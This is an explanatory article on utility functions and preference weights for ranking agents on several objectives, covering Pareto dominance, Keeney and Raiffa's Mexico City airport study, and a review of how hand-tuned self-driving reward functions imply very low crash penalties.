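# Utility functions that rank agents on several objectives, and the preference parameters their designers choose

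## Value vectors, utility functions and preference parameters

In decision theory and machine learning, a utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. Designers of artificial agents need one when they care about more than one quality. For example, a delivery robot should be quick without frightening pedestrians, and a chatbot should help its users but not with everything they ask for. Measuring each quality separately gives each option a list of scores, and these lists have no natural order. A utility function combines the scores into one number that can be used to rank the options. Its parameters record how much of one quality the designer would give up for more of another. Economists developed much of the theory for consumers choosing between bundles of goods, and the same functions now rank engineering designs, learned behaviours and AI models.

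A *candidate* is anything the designer wants to rank, such as an agent, an AI model, a plan or a *policy* (a rule that specifies an agent's action in each situation). Two identical robots with different policies are different candidates. An *objective* is one respect in which candidates receive scores. Higher scores are always better, so energy use, for example, is entered with a minus sign. A candidate's *value vector*, v = (v₁, …, vₙ), lists its scores on n objectives.

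For a language model, the scores may be benchmark results. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, they are expected totals of those rewards. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) train a simulated truck on a three-lane highway. At every step the truck receives three rewards, all in money: the revenue for reaching its destination minus the cost of any collision; the driver's pay for the time elapsed, as a negative amount; and the cost of the electricity, also negative. Each entry in the value vector of the truck's policy is the total of one reward over a trip, with later steps counting for slightly less, averaged over many possible trips.

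The value vector alone does not determine which policy to use. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) point out in *It's a matter of timescale* that one component may improve while another gets worse. They therefore also require a utility function and a decision about whether to apply it to each step, each trip or the long-run average.

### Pareto dominance

Some candidates can be compared without a utility function. One candidate *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Anybody who wants more of each objective should prefer the dominating candidate, whatever their priorities.

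Three imaginary assistants have these scores out of 100 for helpfulness and safety, in that order: A (90, 40), B (62, 62) and C (35, 90). A fourth assistant at (60, 35) could not be the best choice, because A and B both dominate it. None of A, B and C dominates another, so dominance alone leaves all six orders of the three possible.

Usually neither of two candidates dominates the other, and adding objectives makes dominance even rarer. In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) calculate the probability of dominance between two arbitrary candidates, assuming that the objectives are independent and that ties never happen. Each candidate is then equally likely to be better on any given objective. The first is better on all n objectives with probability 1/2ⁿ, and so is the second, so the chance that either dominates the other is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.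 This is one half with two objectives and 1 in 512 with ten. Positive correlation between objectives raises the chance, and negative correlation, as between conflicting objectives, lowers it.

Allmendinger and colleagues also generated 30 random test problems, each with ten yes-or-no design choices and so 1,024 possible solutions, and counted the solutions that no other solution dominates. Fewer than 5% qualified with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with twenty, so dominance rules out almost no solutions when there are twenty unrelated objectives.

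### Four utility functions

A utility function u(v; θ) depends on the candidate's value vector, v, and the *preference vector*, θ, which holds the parameters that encode somebody's priorities. Testing the candidate can determine v but not θ, because θ describes what somebody wants.

Four forms cover most of what designers use. The threshold rule appears here for two objectives.

| Form | u(v; θ) | What θ contains |
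|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (linear utility) | w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ | weights w, none negative, adding up to 1 |
| Weighted product | v₁^(w₁) × … × vₙ^(wₙ) | the same weights, now as exponents |
| Weighted Chebyshev | −max over i of wᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ) | weights w and an ideal point z |
| Threshold rule | v₁ if v₂ ≥ t, otherwise 0 | the threshold t |

The Chebyshev form (some papers write Tchebycheff) starts from an ideal point, a vector with the best score one could wish for on each objective. It multiplies the candidate's shortfall on each objective by that objective's weight and keeps only the largest result as the distance from the ideal point. The minus sign gives a smaller distance a higher utility. The threshold rule suits a designer who needs a minimum on one objective. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) gives a version that assigns a fixed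 utility once a score reaches its minimum and zero utility below it. The version in the table takes the candidates that meet the minimum on the second objective and ranks them by the first.

Applied to the three assistants, with (100, 100) as the ideal point, the four forms give these utilities:

| Utility function | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 65 | 62 | 62.5 | A |
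| Sum, safety weight 0.7 | 55 | 62 | 73.5 | C |
| Product, equal weights | 60 | 62 | 56.1 | B |
| Product, safety weight 0.7 | 51.0 | 62 | 67.8 | C |
| Chebyshev, equal weights | −30 | −19 | −32.5 | B |
| Chebyshev, safety weight 0.7 | −42 | −26.6 | −19.5 | C |
| Threshold, safety at least 60 | 0 | 62 | 35 | B |
| Threshold, safety at least 80 | 0 | 0 | 35 | C |

Each assistant can therefore win. Raising the safety weight from 0.5 to 0.7 changes the winner, and so does keeping equal weights but replacing the sum with a product. Equal weights do not produce a neutral ranking, because the ranking also depends on the form of the function.

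The pattern follows from the *exchange rate* between the objectives, which is the number of points of one that are worth a point of the other. In a weighted sum, this rate is the ratio of the two weights, so it is the same everywhere. C scores 55 points lower than A on helpfulness and 50 points higher on safety, so they tie when a point of safety is worth exactly 1.1 points of helpfulness, at a safety weight of 55/105, or about 0.524. A wins at lower safety weights and C at higher ones. B never wins because it lies below the straight line that joins A and C.

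In the equal-weight product, the rate at which safety trades for helpfulness is the candidate's helpfulness score divided by its safety score. A point of safety is therefore worth 90/40 = 2.25 points of helpfulness at A, but only 35/90, or about 0.39, at C. Each specialist is weak on the objective that the product values more at its position, which favours the all-rounder B. B ranks first for safety weights between roughly 0.46 and 0.61. Chebyshev utility, which depends only on the worst weighted shortfall, favours B even more and ranks it first from about 0.39 to 0.63.

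*GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that take a preference vector as input, reports that most reinforcement-learning methods use weighted sums because they are simple, whereas a Chebyshev function needs an ideal point that nobody knows in advance. The benchmark therefore estimates this point during training. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a smoothed Chebyshev function with an extra parameter μ. When μ is near zero, the function behaves like the Chebyshev form, and as μ grows, its ranking approaches that of the weighted sum. The choice of μ can therefore affect which agent ranks first, even though it looks like a technical detail of training. For the three assistants, with equal weights and scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, B leads when μ is small and A overtakes it at a μ of about 0.5.

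### Two checks on any form

A utility function u should at least respect dominance, meaning that u rises whenever one vector dominates another. Rădulescu and colleagues call this assumption minimal, since it amounts to always wanting more of each objective. In *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities*, Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2023) prove that under this assumption, no candidate dominates the winner, because a dominating candidate would have had a higher utility and won instead. A weighted sum respects dominance as long as every weight is above zero. The Chebyshev form meets only a weaker condition, because its value is sure to rise only when every score improves. An assistant at (62, 70) dominates B, yet with equal weights both have a worst shortfall of 19 and they tie. Adding a small multiple of the weighted sum breaks such ties.

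The other check concerns units. Utility functions are sensitive to the scales of the objectives, as Tu and colleagues note, and practitioners often rescale every objective to run from 0 to 1 first. Suppose someone records safety as a fraction, so that A has 0.4 and C has 0.9, but leaves helpfulness out of 100. Equal weights now give A 45.2 and C about 18, and safety has all but vanished from the ranking. (The weighted product escapes this particular trap, since a change of unit multiplies every candidate's utility by the same factor.)

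Rescaling the scores can also change the ranking. If the worst of the three scores on each objective becomes 0 and the best becomes 1, A turns into (1, 0) and C into (0, 1). With equal weights they now tie, although A led by 2.5 points on the original scale. A weight therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the units of the score it multiplies. Pathare and colleagues avoid this problem by expressing all three of the truck's objectives in money, so with equal weights, a unit of currency saved on electricity counts as much as one saved on the driver.

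### When a utility function exists

So far, the ranking has come from a utility function. One can also start with a person's preferences and ask whether any utility function u matches them, meaning that u is higher for one candidate than for another exactly when the person prefers the first.

A utility function can represent a person's preferences over finitely many candidates if and only if those preferences meet two conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). They must be *complete*, meaning that for any two candidates the person prefers one or is indifferent. They must also be *transitive*, meaning that a person who finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, finds X at least as good as Z. Dean's *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization* proves that these conditions are sufficient by assigning numbers to candidates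 one at a time. If the person is indifferent between a new candidate and an earlier one, the new candidate gets the same number. If the person prefers it to all the earlier candidates, it gets the highest number plus 1, and if the person prefers all of them to it, it gets the lowest number minus 1. Otherwise, it gets the number halfway between those of the best candidate below it and the worst candidate above it. Transitivity guarantees that the first of those two numbers is lower than the second.

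Both conditions can fail when there are several objectives. A buyer might compare cars X and Y on speed, Y and Z on safety, and X and Z on looks, using the difference that stands out in each pair. The buyer may then prefer Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z, and no assignment of one number to each car can represent those preferences. Some philosophers see nothing wrong with such a cycle. The classic reply is that the buyer would pay a little for each swap around the cycle and end up with the original car and less money.

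Completeness is a more doubtful requirement than transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many philosophers think rationality doesn't require this, and most decision theorists require only that the gaps in a person's preferences could be filled without contradiction. Pareto dominance is itself a preference that is transitive but far from complete. Choosing u and θ fills all its gaps at once, including those where the designer never had an opinion. This is convenient, but it is also a reason to check how the function ranks pairs that nobody had in mind when writing it.

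If the candidates could have any value vector, there would be infinitely many of them and Dean's procedure would never finish. Gérard Debreu, building on Samuel Eilenberg, showed in the 1950s that complete and transitive preferences still have a utility function if they are also *continuous*. This means that if someone strictly prefers v to y, they also prefer every vector close enough to v over y, and prefer v over every vector close enough to y. Caldini (2023), in *On the notion of measurable utility*, gives the theorem for any connected and separable space, which includes Rⁿ, the space of all lists of n real numbers. On such a space, complete and transitive preferences have a continuous utility function exactly when they are continuous.

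Preferences need not be continuous to have a utility function. The threshold rule is a utility function, even though it jumps at t and the preferences behind it are therefore not continuous. Without continuity, however, a utility function may not exist. The standard counterexample is the lexicographic order, which uses the second objective only to break ties on the first. *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) restates the known result that no utility function on the plane, continuous or not, represents this order.

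### Order and difference

These theorems give an *ordinal* utility function, meaning that only the order of its numbers matters. Any strictly increasing transformation of it represents the same preferences. Dean's example is a person who picks Jaffa Cakes over Kit Kats and Kit Kats over crisps. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices, but so do 100, 10 and −100, so we can't infer from the choices how much more the person likes Jaffa Cakes.

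Ordinal utilities are enough to rank outcomes, but averaging them is unreliable because the average depends on more than their order. Suppose one agent gets utilities of 2 and 4 on two tasks and another gets 0 and 5. The first agent has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps the four numbers in the same order, but it raises the second agent's average to 5 and puts that agent ahead.

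Averaging utilities or comparing the gaps between them requires a *cardinal* utility function, whose differences are also meaningful. In Caldini's definition, u(x) − u(y) is at least u(z) − u(w) exactly when getting x in place of y is at least as great an improvement as getting z in place of w. Such a function leaves much less freedom, because one may only multiply it by a positive constant and add another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The usual way to obtain one is to ask people to choose between lotteries, which are options with random outcomes and known probabilities.

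Even when a designer wants only a ranking, the differences between the scores that go into the function matter. Squaring each safety score and dividing by 100 turns 40, 62 and 90 into 16, 38.4 and 81. The assistants keep their order on safety, but under equal weights A now has 53, B 50.2 and C 58, so C replaces A in first place. A weighted sum treats the step from 40 to 50 on a safety test as equal in value to the step from 80 to 90, and anyone who uses one should be prepared to defend that assumption.

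### Who sets the preference vector

The designer may fix θ before training, but that is often too early. Rădulescu and colleagues describe cases where the priorities are still unknown when the agent has to learn, for instance because they depend on market prices that will change before the agent is used. They also describe cases where nobody can ever write the priorities down. For example, a seriously ill patient weighing the chance of a cure against side effects would struggle to state a formula. In both cases, they recommend computing a *coverage set*, a collection of policies that contains a best one for every utility function the user might have. The user later supplies θ or just picks a policy. Pathare and colleagues take a similar approach with their truck. One trained policy takes the weights as an input, so an operator can change them without retraining when electricity prices rise.

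Public bodies set such parameters too. In health care, several countries use the quality-adjusted life year, which gives a year of healthy life a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, and compare treatments by their cost per adjusted year. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* uses this measure to show both the value of explicit numbers and the problems they cause. Most sighted people would give a year of blindness a low utility, and a health service that adopts their figure values blind people's lives below those of others. The textbook still favours explicit utilities because people can then argue about them, and because otherwise "someone else's utilities" end up inside AI tools. It also recommends sensitivity analysis, which means varying the parameters to see when the decision changes. For the three assistants, equal weights put A first, but a safety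 weight higher by 0.024 would have put C level with A.

Utility is harder to define for a group than for one person. Rădulescu and colleagues imagine friends choosing a holiday together. They all get the same price, beach and museums, but disagree about what these are worth. Adding up their utilities assumes that one person's unit of utility equals another's, which neither ordinal nor cardinal utility supports. Two friends may rank every option the same way, even though one loves the top choice and the other finds it only the least bad.

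Averaging the weights instead leaves the same difficulty. If one reviewer of the three assistants gives safety a weight of 0.3 and another gives it 0.7, the first wants A and the second wants C. With the average weight of 0.5, A wins on the original scores, but A and C tie on the rescaled ones.

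## The Mexico City airport study and how a client's answers become a utility function

In 1971, Mexico's Ministry of Public Works had to advise the president on how to develop Mexico City's airports over the rest of the century. Three consultants, Ralph Keeney, Howard Raiffa and Richard de Neufville, helped the ministry compare its options. In *Airport Development for Mexico City*, a chapter of a textbook first published in 1976, Keeney and Raiffa (1993) report that the three spent a total of 50 working days on the project. The consultants interviewed their client and calculated the preference vector from the answers, whereas designers of artificial agents often set weights by trial and error or have a machine learn preferences from people's comparisons.

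Each candidate was a plan that assigned types of aircraft, such as domestic, international and military, to airports in the Mexico City area. The main alternative to the existing airport was a new one at Zumpango, 40 kilometres to the north. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) lists six objectives: capacity, cost, safety, social disruption, noise and access time.

The analysts adapted the measures to cover effects spread over decades, as Keeney (1973) explains in *A Decision Analysis with Multiple Objectives*. Nobody could predict a plan's effects exactly, so the analysts described them with probabilities, which made each plan a lottery over value vectors. To rank plans by average utility over the possible outcomes, they needed a cardinal utility function. They fitted this function to the preferences of one official, the Director of Airports.

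### Which questions can stand alone

The Director could not have rated every possible outcome, because even five levels for each of the six objectives give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. In Keeney's method, the analyst asks about one or two objectives at a time and holds the others at some fixed level. This works only if the answers would be the same at any other fixed level, which the independence conditions require.

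Two objectives are *preferentially independent* of the others if the client's trade-offs between the two do not depend on the levels of the rest. Suppose the Director would spend an extra 100 million pesos to shorten the average journey to the airport by ten minutes. Under preferential independence, the Director would spend the same amount whether the airport handled 50 flights an hour or 130. The condition fails if the Director would pay less at the smaller airport because fewer passengers would benefit.

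An objective is *utility independent* of the others if the client's preferences among lotteries on that objective do not depend on the levels of the others. The idea goes back to Keeney's 1969 doctoral thesis, which Raiffa supervised. In *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, a paper adapted from the thesis, Keeney uses the condition to make utility functions easier to fit.

To see how it can fail, suppose the old and new airports' capacities were separate objectives. An official must choose between a certain 40 flights an hour at the old airport and a coin toss between 20 and 70. If the new airport has plenty of spare capacity, the official may accept the toss because its average is higher. If the new airport has no spare capacity, 20 flights an hour would be a disaster, and the official may take the certain 40. The official's willingness to take a risk at the old airport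 then depends on capacity at the new one.

*Additive independence* is more demanding. It requires the client to care only about the probabilities of the scores on each objective separately, not about which scores occur together. For example, a designer might choose between two coin tosses that set an AI assistant's scores on helpfulness and safety. The first gives either the best scores on both or the worst scores on both. The second gives the best score on one and the worst on the other, with the coin deciding which. Each objective has an even chance of its best and worst scores in both tosses, so additive independence requires the designer to be indifferent between them. A designer who prefers the second toss because it rules out the worst scores on both objectives violates the condition.

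A workable utility function does not require additive independence. By Keeney's main theorem, a utility function over three or more objectives must be either additive or multiplicative if one objective is utility independent of all the others and each pair containing it is preferentially independent of the rest. For six objectives, this requires checking five pairs and one single objective. Keeney's 1974 paper *Multiplicative Utility Functions* points out that the number of assumptions always equals the number of objectives, and that each concerns either a trade-off between two objectives or lotteries over one. A client can reasonably be expected to judge such questions.

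### From indifference to numbers

Once the conditions hold, the analyst fits a utility function uᵢ to each objective, with 0 for the worst level under consideration and 1 for the best. Suppose the worst access time is 90 minutes and the best is 12. The analyst offers the client a choice between a coin toss over these two times and a certain time, and varies the certain time until the client is indifferent. If that happens at 60 minutes, then 60 minutes has a utility of 0.5, the expected utility of the toss. The average of the toss is 51 minutes, so this client accepts a longer journey to avoid the risk. The analyst then uses a toss between 12 and 60 minutes to find the time with a utility of 0.75, and a toss between 60 and 90 minutes to find the time with a utility of 0.25, and draws a curve through these points. The curve can give different values to equal reductions in access time, which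 a weighted sum of raw scores cannot do.

The analyst then has to combine the six curves. Each objective has a *scaling constant*, kᵢ, which is the utility of an outcome with the best level on objective i and the worst level on all the others. The analyst can find one of these constants by asking the client to choose between the corresponding outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best level on every objective with probability p and the worst level on every objective otherwise. The lottery's expected utility is p, so the scaling constant is the value of p at which the client is indifferent.

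The analyst can find the other constants from trade-offs that involve no gambles. Suppose capacity has a constant of 0.60. The analyst describes two plans, one with the best cost and the worst capacity, and the other with the worst cost and an intermediate capacity. Everything else is at its worst in both. If the client is indifferent between the plans when the intermediate capacity has a utility of 0.8 on the capacity curve, the constant for cost is 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.48.

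These are in fact the constants for capacity and cost in the airport study. The full set was:

| Objective | Measure | Scaling constant |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | aircraft operations per hour | 0.60 |
| Cost | pesos | 0.48 |
| Safety | people killed or seriously injured per accident | 0.35 |
| Social disruption | people displaced | 0.18 |
| Noise | people exposed to high noise levels | 0.18 |
| Access time | minutes of travel | 0.10 |

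An analyst should ask more questions than the minimum, because extra answers show whether the client is consistent. The work stays manageable as objectives are added, since n objectives need only n curves and n constants. In *Energy Policy and Value Tradeoffs*, Keeney (1975) fits a function with eleven objectives, including deaths, radioactive waste and electricity generated, and prints the dialogue with the client.

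### The multiplicative form and the weighted sum

The constants in the table add up to 1.89, so they cannot be the weights of a weighted sum, which must add up to 1. The multiplicative form combines them as follows:

1 + K·u = (1 + K·k₁·u₁) × (1 + K·k₂·u₂) × … × (1 + K·kₙ·uₙ)

K can be calculated without asking the client any more questions. An outcome with the best level on every objective must have a utility of 1, so setting u and every uᵢ to 1 leaves an equation in which K is the only unknown. K = 0 always solves this equation, but when the constants do not add up to 1, the correct K is the only other solution above −1. For the airport constants, K is about −0.877.

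Multiplying out the brackets shows what K does. With two objectives,

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + K·k₁·k₂·u₁·u₂.

The first two terms are a weighted sum, and the last is an interaction. With more objectives, there are more interaction terms, but every one of them contains K. If the constants add up to 1, the only solution above −1 is K = 0. All the interactions vanish, and the utility is k₁u₁ + … + kₙuₙ. (The original formula becomes 1 = 1 when K is exactly 0, so one has to subtract 1 from both sides and divide by K before setting it to 0.)

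When the constants add up to more than 1, K is negative, and an improvement on one objective is worth less if the others are already good. Raising capacity from worst to best adds 0.60 to the Director's utility when the other objectives are at their worst, but only 0.16 when they are at their best. When the constants add up to less than 1, K is positive and improvements reinforce each other.

A negative K also implies a dislike of doing badly on every objective at once. Suppose the last four objectives in the table are at their worst levels. A coin toss that sets capacity and cost either both at their best or both at their worst has an expected utility of 0.41. A toss that sets one at its best and the other at its worst has an expected utility of 0.54. A weighted sum would give both tosses the same expected utility.

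The difference can also change the ranking of outcomes that involve no chance. Under the Director's function, an imaginary plan with the best capacity and the worst level on everything else scores 0.60, while one with the best safety, social disruption and access time but the worst capacity, cost and noise scores 0.53. Dividing the constants by 1.89 to use them as weights in a sum changes the scores to 0.32 and 0.33, which reverses the order.

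How much this matters in practice is debatable. Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*, point out that additive models approximate other models rather well when more of each objective is always better. They also doubt that anyone can rigorously test the independence conditions in a complex real decision, because the client would have to rank complicated alternatives consistently, and clients hire analysts because they cannot do that. Keeney likewise accepts the additive and multiplicative forms as approximations when the conditions do not hold exactly. The two imaginary plans are also extreme, and their scores are close. Still, the additive form would not have saved the analysts any interviews, because both forms need the same six curves and six constants.

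### When a sum is enough

Under the conditions of Keeney's theorem, the utility function is a weighted sum if additive independence also holds. One comparison between coin tosses like the pair above is enough to check this, because a client who is indifferent between them must have K = 0. With only two objectives, there is no preferential independence to test, since no third objective could affect the trade-off. Instead, each objective must be utility independent of the other. The function is then either additive or multiplicative, and the client's comparison of the coin tosses again determines which.

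A client who faces no uncertainty can use a sum under weaker conditions. If there are three or more objectives and the client's preferences are continuous, it is enough that every pair of objectives is preferentially independent of the rest. Keeney describes a study of a small school district in which nine officials considered how to divide money among English, science, mathematics and social studies. The analyst confirmed the condition for each pair of subjects and could then write each official's preferences as a sum. But this sum is only an ordinal utility function, so its expected value may not rank lotteries correctly.

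Two objectives again need special treatment, even without uncertainty. Suppose a designer scores assistants on helpfulness and safety, in that order, and is indifferent between (40, 62) and (50, 55), and also between (50, 70) and (58, 62). If the designer's utility is a sum of one function of helpfulness and one of safety, adding the two equations and cancelling the common terms shows that the designer must also be indifferent between (40, 70) and (58, 55). Decision theorists call this requirement the Thomsen condition. A designer who isn't indifferent between the last two assistants cannot have an additive utility function, whatever functions are applied to the two scores.

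### What happened to the advice

After the six-objective model left the matter unsettled, Keeney and de Neufville built a second model to examine how the government should proceed. It included political effects, prestige and the flexibility to change course later. Keeney reports that the work strongly influenced the ministry's recommendations to the president, but that its effect on the final decision is unclear.

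Sandford Borins, whose doctoral dissertation on airport planning in Toronto drew on Raiffa's work, recalls that the ministry wanted to close the existing airport and build a new one at Zumpango. Raiffa recommended upgrading the old airport before making such a large and irreversible commitment. Local opposition blocked the Zumpango project, and the old airport eventually grew to a capacity of nearly 40 million passengers a year. Borins considers the advice prescient. This outcome is some evidence for the analysts' forecasts and caution, but it cannot show that the Director's scaling constants were right, because they describe what the Director wanted.

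A better test of a fitted function is whether it predicts new choices by the same person. Keeney describes such a test with twenty US Air Force pilots, who judged how safe it would be to land under various combinations of cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. The experimenters fitted a function to each pilot, then compared its predictions with the pilot's choices in forty new pairs of situations. They judged the results satisfactory.

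Even a function that passes this test represents only the person who answered the questions. The Director's function counts the people a new airport would displace and gives that number a constant of 0.18, but the displaced families might have chosen a much higher one. Other analysts of the period questioned more people. In a study of treatments for cleft lip and palate, 89 clinicians and 30 parents filled in questionnaires, and their preferences differed little. A study of nuclear power sites in New England fitted separate functions for environmentalists, electricity companies, regulators and local groups.

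### Why a weight does not measure importance

In the table, safety has a smaller constant than cost, which means that the Director valued going from the worst to the best accident toll less than going from the worst to the best cost. The constants depend on these ranges, so they do not show whether the Director cared more about money than about lives. If every plan had been almost equally safe, the constant for safety would have been close to zero, even for a Director who put lives before everything else.

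The same holds for the weights of a weighted sum whose scores run from 0 to 1. In the previous section, rescaling turned assistants A (90, 40) and C (35, 90) into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which tie at equal weights. Suppose these weights are right, and that helpfulness is a count of completed tasks with no upper limit. The designer then raises the top of the helpfulness scale from 90 to 145 to leave room for better assistants. This doubles the range from 55 to 110 points, so A's rescaled helpfulness falls from 1 to 0.5, while C's scores stay the same. With equal weights, A now has a weighted sum of 0.25 and C has 0.5.

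The assistants and the designer's priorities haven't changed, but the weights are wrong. A full step on the helpfulness scale now covers twice as many tasks, so it should count for twice as much relative to safety. With weights of 2/3 for helpfulness and 1/3 for safety, A and C both score 1/3 and tie again.

People often fail to make this correction. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber changed the ranges of objectives and found that people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires. Someone asked "How important is safety?" can answer without thinking about a range, and will probably give much the same answer whatever the range is.

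In *swing weighting*, the designer compares improvements across the full range of each score. The designer imagines an assistant with the worst score on everything, here 35 for helpfulness and 40 for safety, and decides which score to raise to its best level first. If the designer chooses safety, the swing from 40 to 90 gets 100 points, and the designer rates the helpfulness swing from 35 to 90 relative to it. If the helpfulness swing gets 80 points, dividing by the total of 180 gives weights of about 0.56 for safety and 0.44 for helpfulness. Since these weights cover ranges of 50 and 55 points, one point of safety is worth 1.375 points of helpfulness. This is above the rate of 1.1 at which A and C tie, so C ranks higher.

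In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), Gregory Fischer found that weights responded more to the range when people judged swings or explicit trade-offs than when they rated importance directly. However, swing weighting does not test whether adding the objectives' utilities is appropriate. Each swing, like each scaling constant, is judged with every other objective at its worst level, and dividing by the total then forces the weights to add up to 1. Dividing the Director of Airports' constants this way, when they added up to 1.89, would have removed the interactions between objectives without anyone noticing.

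## Self-driving reward functions and what hand-set weights imply

Researchers who train self-driving cars by reinforcement learning have mostly set their weights by trial and error, without interviews like those in Mexico City. The weights still imply trade-offs that nobody was asked about, such as how many crashes a finished trip is worth. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) worked out some of these trade-offs in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They reviewed 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 and studied ten closely, writing to the researchers for details missing from the papers.

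### Reading an exchange rate out of a reward function

A reward function scores the car at every time step, usually with a weighted sum of a few measurements, such as the car's speed and whether it has just hit something. As with the simulated truck, the rewards add up over a drive, but here they form a single utility, G, and policies are ranked by their average G. The weights therefore determine how much progress makes up for a collision.

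The reward function that came with CARLA, a driving simulator from 2017, gives 1 point per metre of progress. It subtracts 0.00002 points for a collision that does the maximum damage, which is equivalent to losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. It subtracts 2 points for veering completely into the other lane, which is equivalent to losing two metres.

The exchange rate is harder to work out when the car earns points at every step. CIRL, a 2018 driving system, awards points equal to the car's speed in kilometres per hour ten times a second and subtracts 100 points if the car hits a pedestrian. At 60 kilometres per hour, the car earns 100 points in a sixth of a second, over less than three metres of road. Halving the step length would double the points for driving but not change the collision penalty, so readers need the step length to work out the rate. Only one of the ten papers fully described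 its reward function, step length, discounting and conditions for ending a drive.

### A crash against a parked car

Most people would rather leave a car parked than send it on a trip that is certain to end in a crash. Knox and colleagues checked whether the reward functions agree. They calculated G for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and for a car that never moves. Four of their results, with the utility of a successful drive for comparison, are:

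| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| A roundabout task (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| An intersection task (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

Nine of the ten papers allow this comparison (in the tenth, collisions seem to be impossible), and seven of the nine reward functions rank the drive that ends in a crash above the parked car. One of the seven comes from a racing video game, where a crash hurts nobody. The calculations rest on assumptions about speeds and distances, such as a one-kilometre route where a paper gave no length, but most of the differences in reward are so large that other reasonable assumptions would not change the ranking. The calculations count later rewards in full, but nearly all the teams discounted them in training. Discounting would make the penalty for a crash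 at the end of a drive even smaller relative to the reward for the progress before it.

### How many kilometres per collision

Two functions rank the three outcomes sensibly, but this does not show that they penalise crashes enough. A real policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes crashes, so Knox and colleagues looked for the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have equal utility:

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

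Keeney's interviews used the same kind of lottery, but there the client supplied p and the analyst inferred the utilities. Here the utilities are known and p follows from them. (The continuity axiom of utility theory requires a person's preferences to have such a p as well.)

The intersection function subtracts 0.01 at every step of 0.2 seconds, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for reaching the far side. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, so it earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway comes after 10 steps and gives −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. A car that never moves runs out of time after 20 seconds, or 100 steps, and gets −1. Therefore

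p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835.

At this rate the car completes 0.835/0.165, or about 5.06, crossings for every crash. The crash adds half a crossing, which makes 5.56 crossings per collision. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the threshold is 110 metres per collision, and the reward function ranks a car that crashes every 120 metres above one that stays parked.

The threshold depends on settings unrelated to safety. For intersections where the car's view is blocked, the same paper allows 60 seconds. The penalty for staying parked is then 3 points, and if nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 47 metres.

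The strictest of the nine functions comes from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds. Its collision penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second. At the system's average speed, the penalty is more than 2,300 points, yet the threshold is only 1.02 kilometres per collision. The drives are 40 metres long and a car that stays parked loses 120 points, so it gains a lot by moving.

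For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk US drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's crash rate, the highest of any, by 37. Even LeTS-Drive's threshold permits about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as this estimate. The human figures include only crashes reported to the police, while a simulator may also count scrapes, but that could hardly explain a factor of 2,000. The intersection function's penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to match the estimated rate for drunk teenagers, which is roughly one collision every 2,000 kilometres.

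### Why the penalties were so low

Eight of the ten teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions. All eight had written a weighted sum, trained a car with it, and changed the weights or objectives until they were satisfied with the driving. Another of the 19 papers, *Quadratic Q-network for Learning Continuous Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), states that its weights were "manually tuned through multiple training episodes".

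This process probably favours low collision penalties. A car that has only begun to learn crashes all the time, so under a heavy penalty it scores best by staying parked and never gets the practice it needs. A designer who sees this will be tempted to lower the penalty until the car moves. One could defend the low penalties on these grounds, since a reward function is useless if the car can't learn from it.

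Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty a learner can cope with depends on how well it drives, whereas the level of risk people will accept does not. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. By the end of training, the car would be maximising the function its designers intended. The reply is persuasive about what the final ranking should be, but the review leaves the empirical question of whether cars can learn well this way to future work.

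The papers rarely distinguished rewards meant to aid training from rewards that expressed goals. At least 13 of the 19 used *reward shaping*, meaning extra rewards that hint at how to drive, such as penalties for changing lanes or leaving the centre of the lane. These hints can make driving worse. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver, and the racing-game paper reported that its car missed the best line because it always tried to stay in the middle of the track. Of the ten papers studied closely, eight used shaping, and none of them stated which rewards were hints and which were goals.

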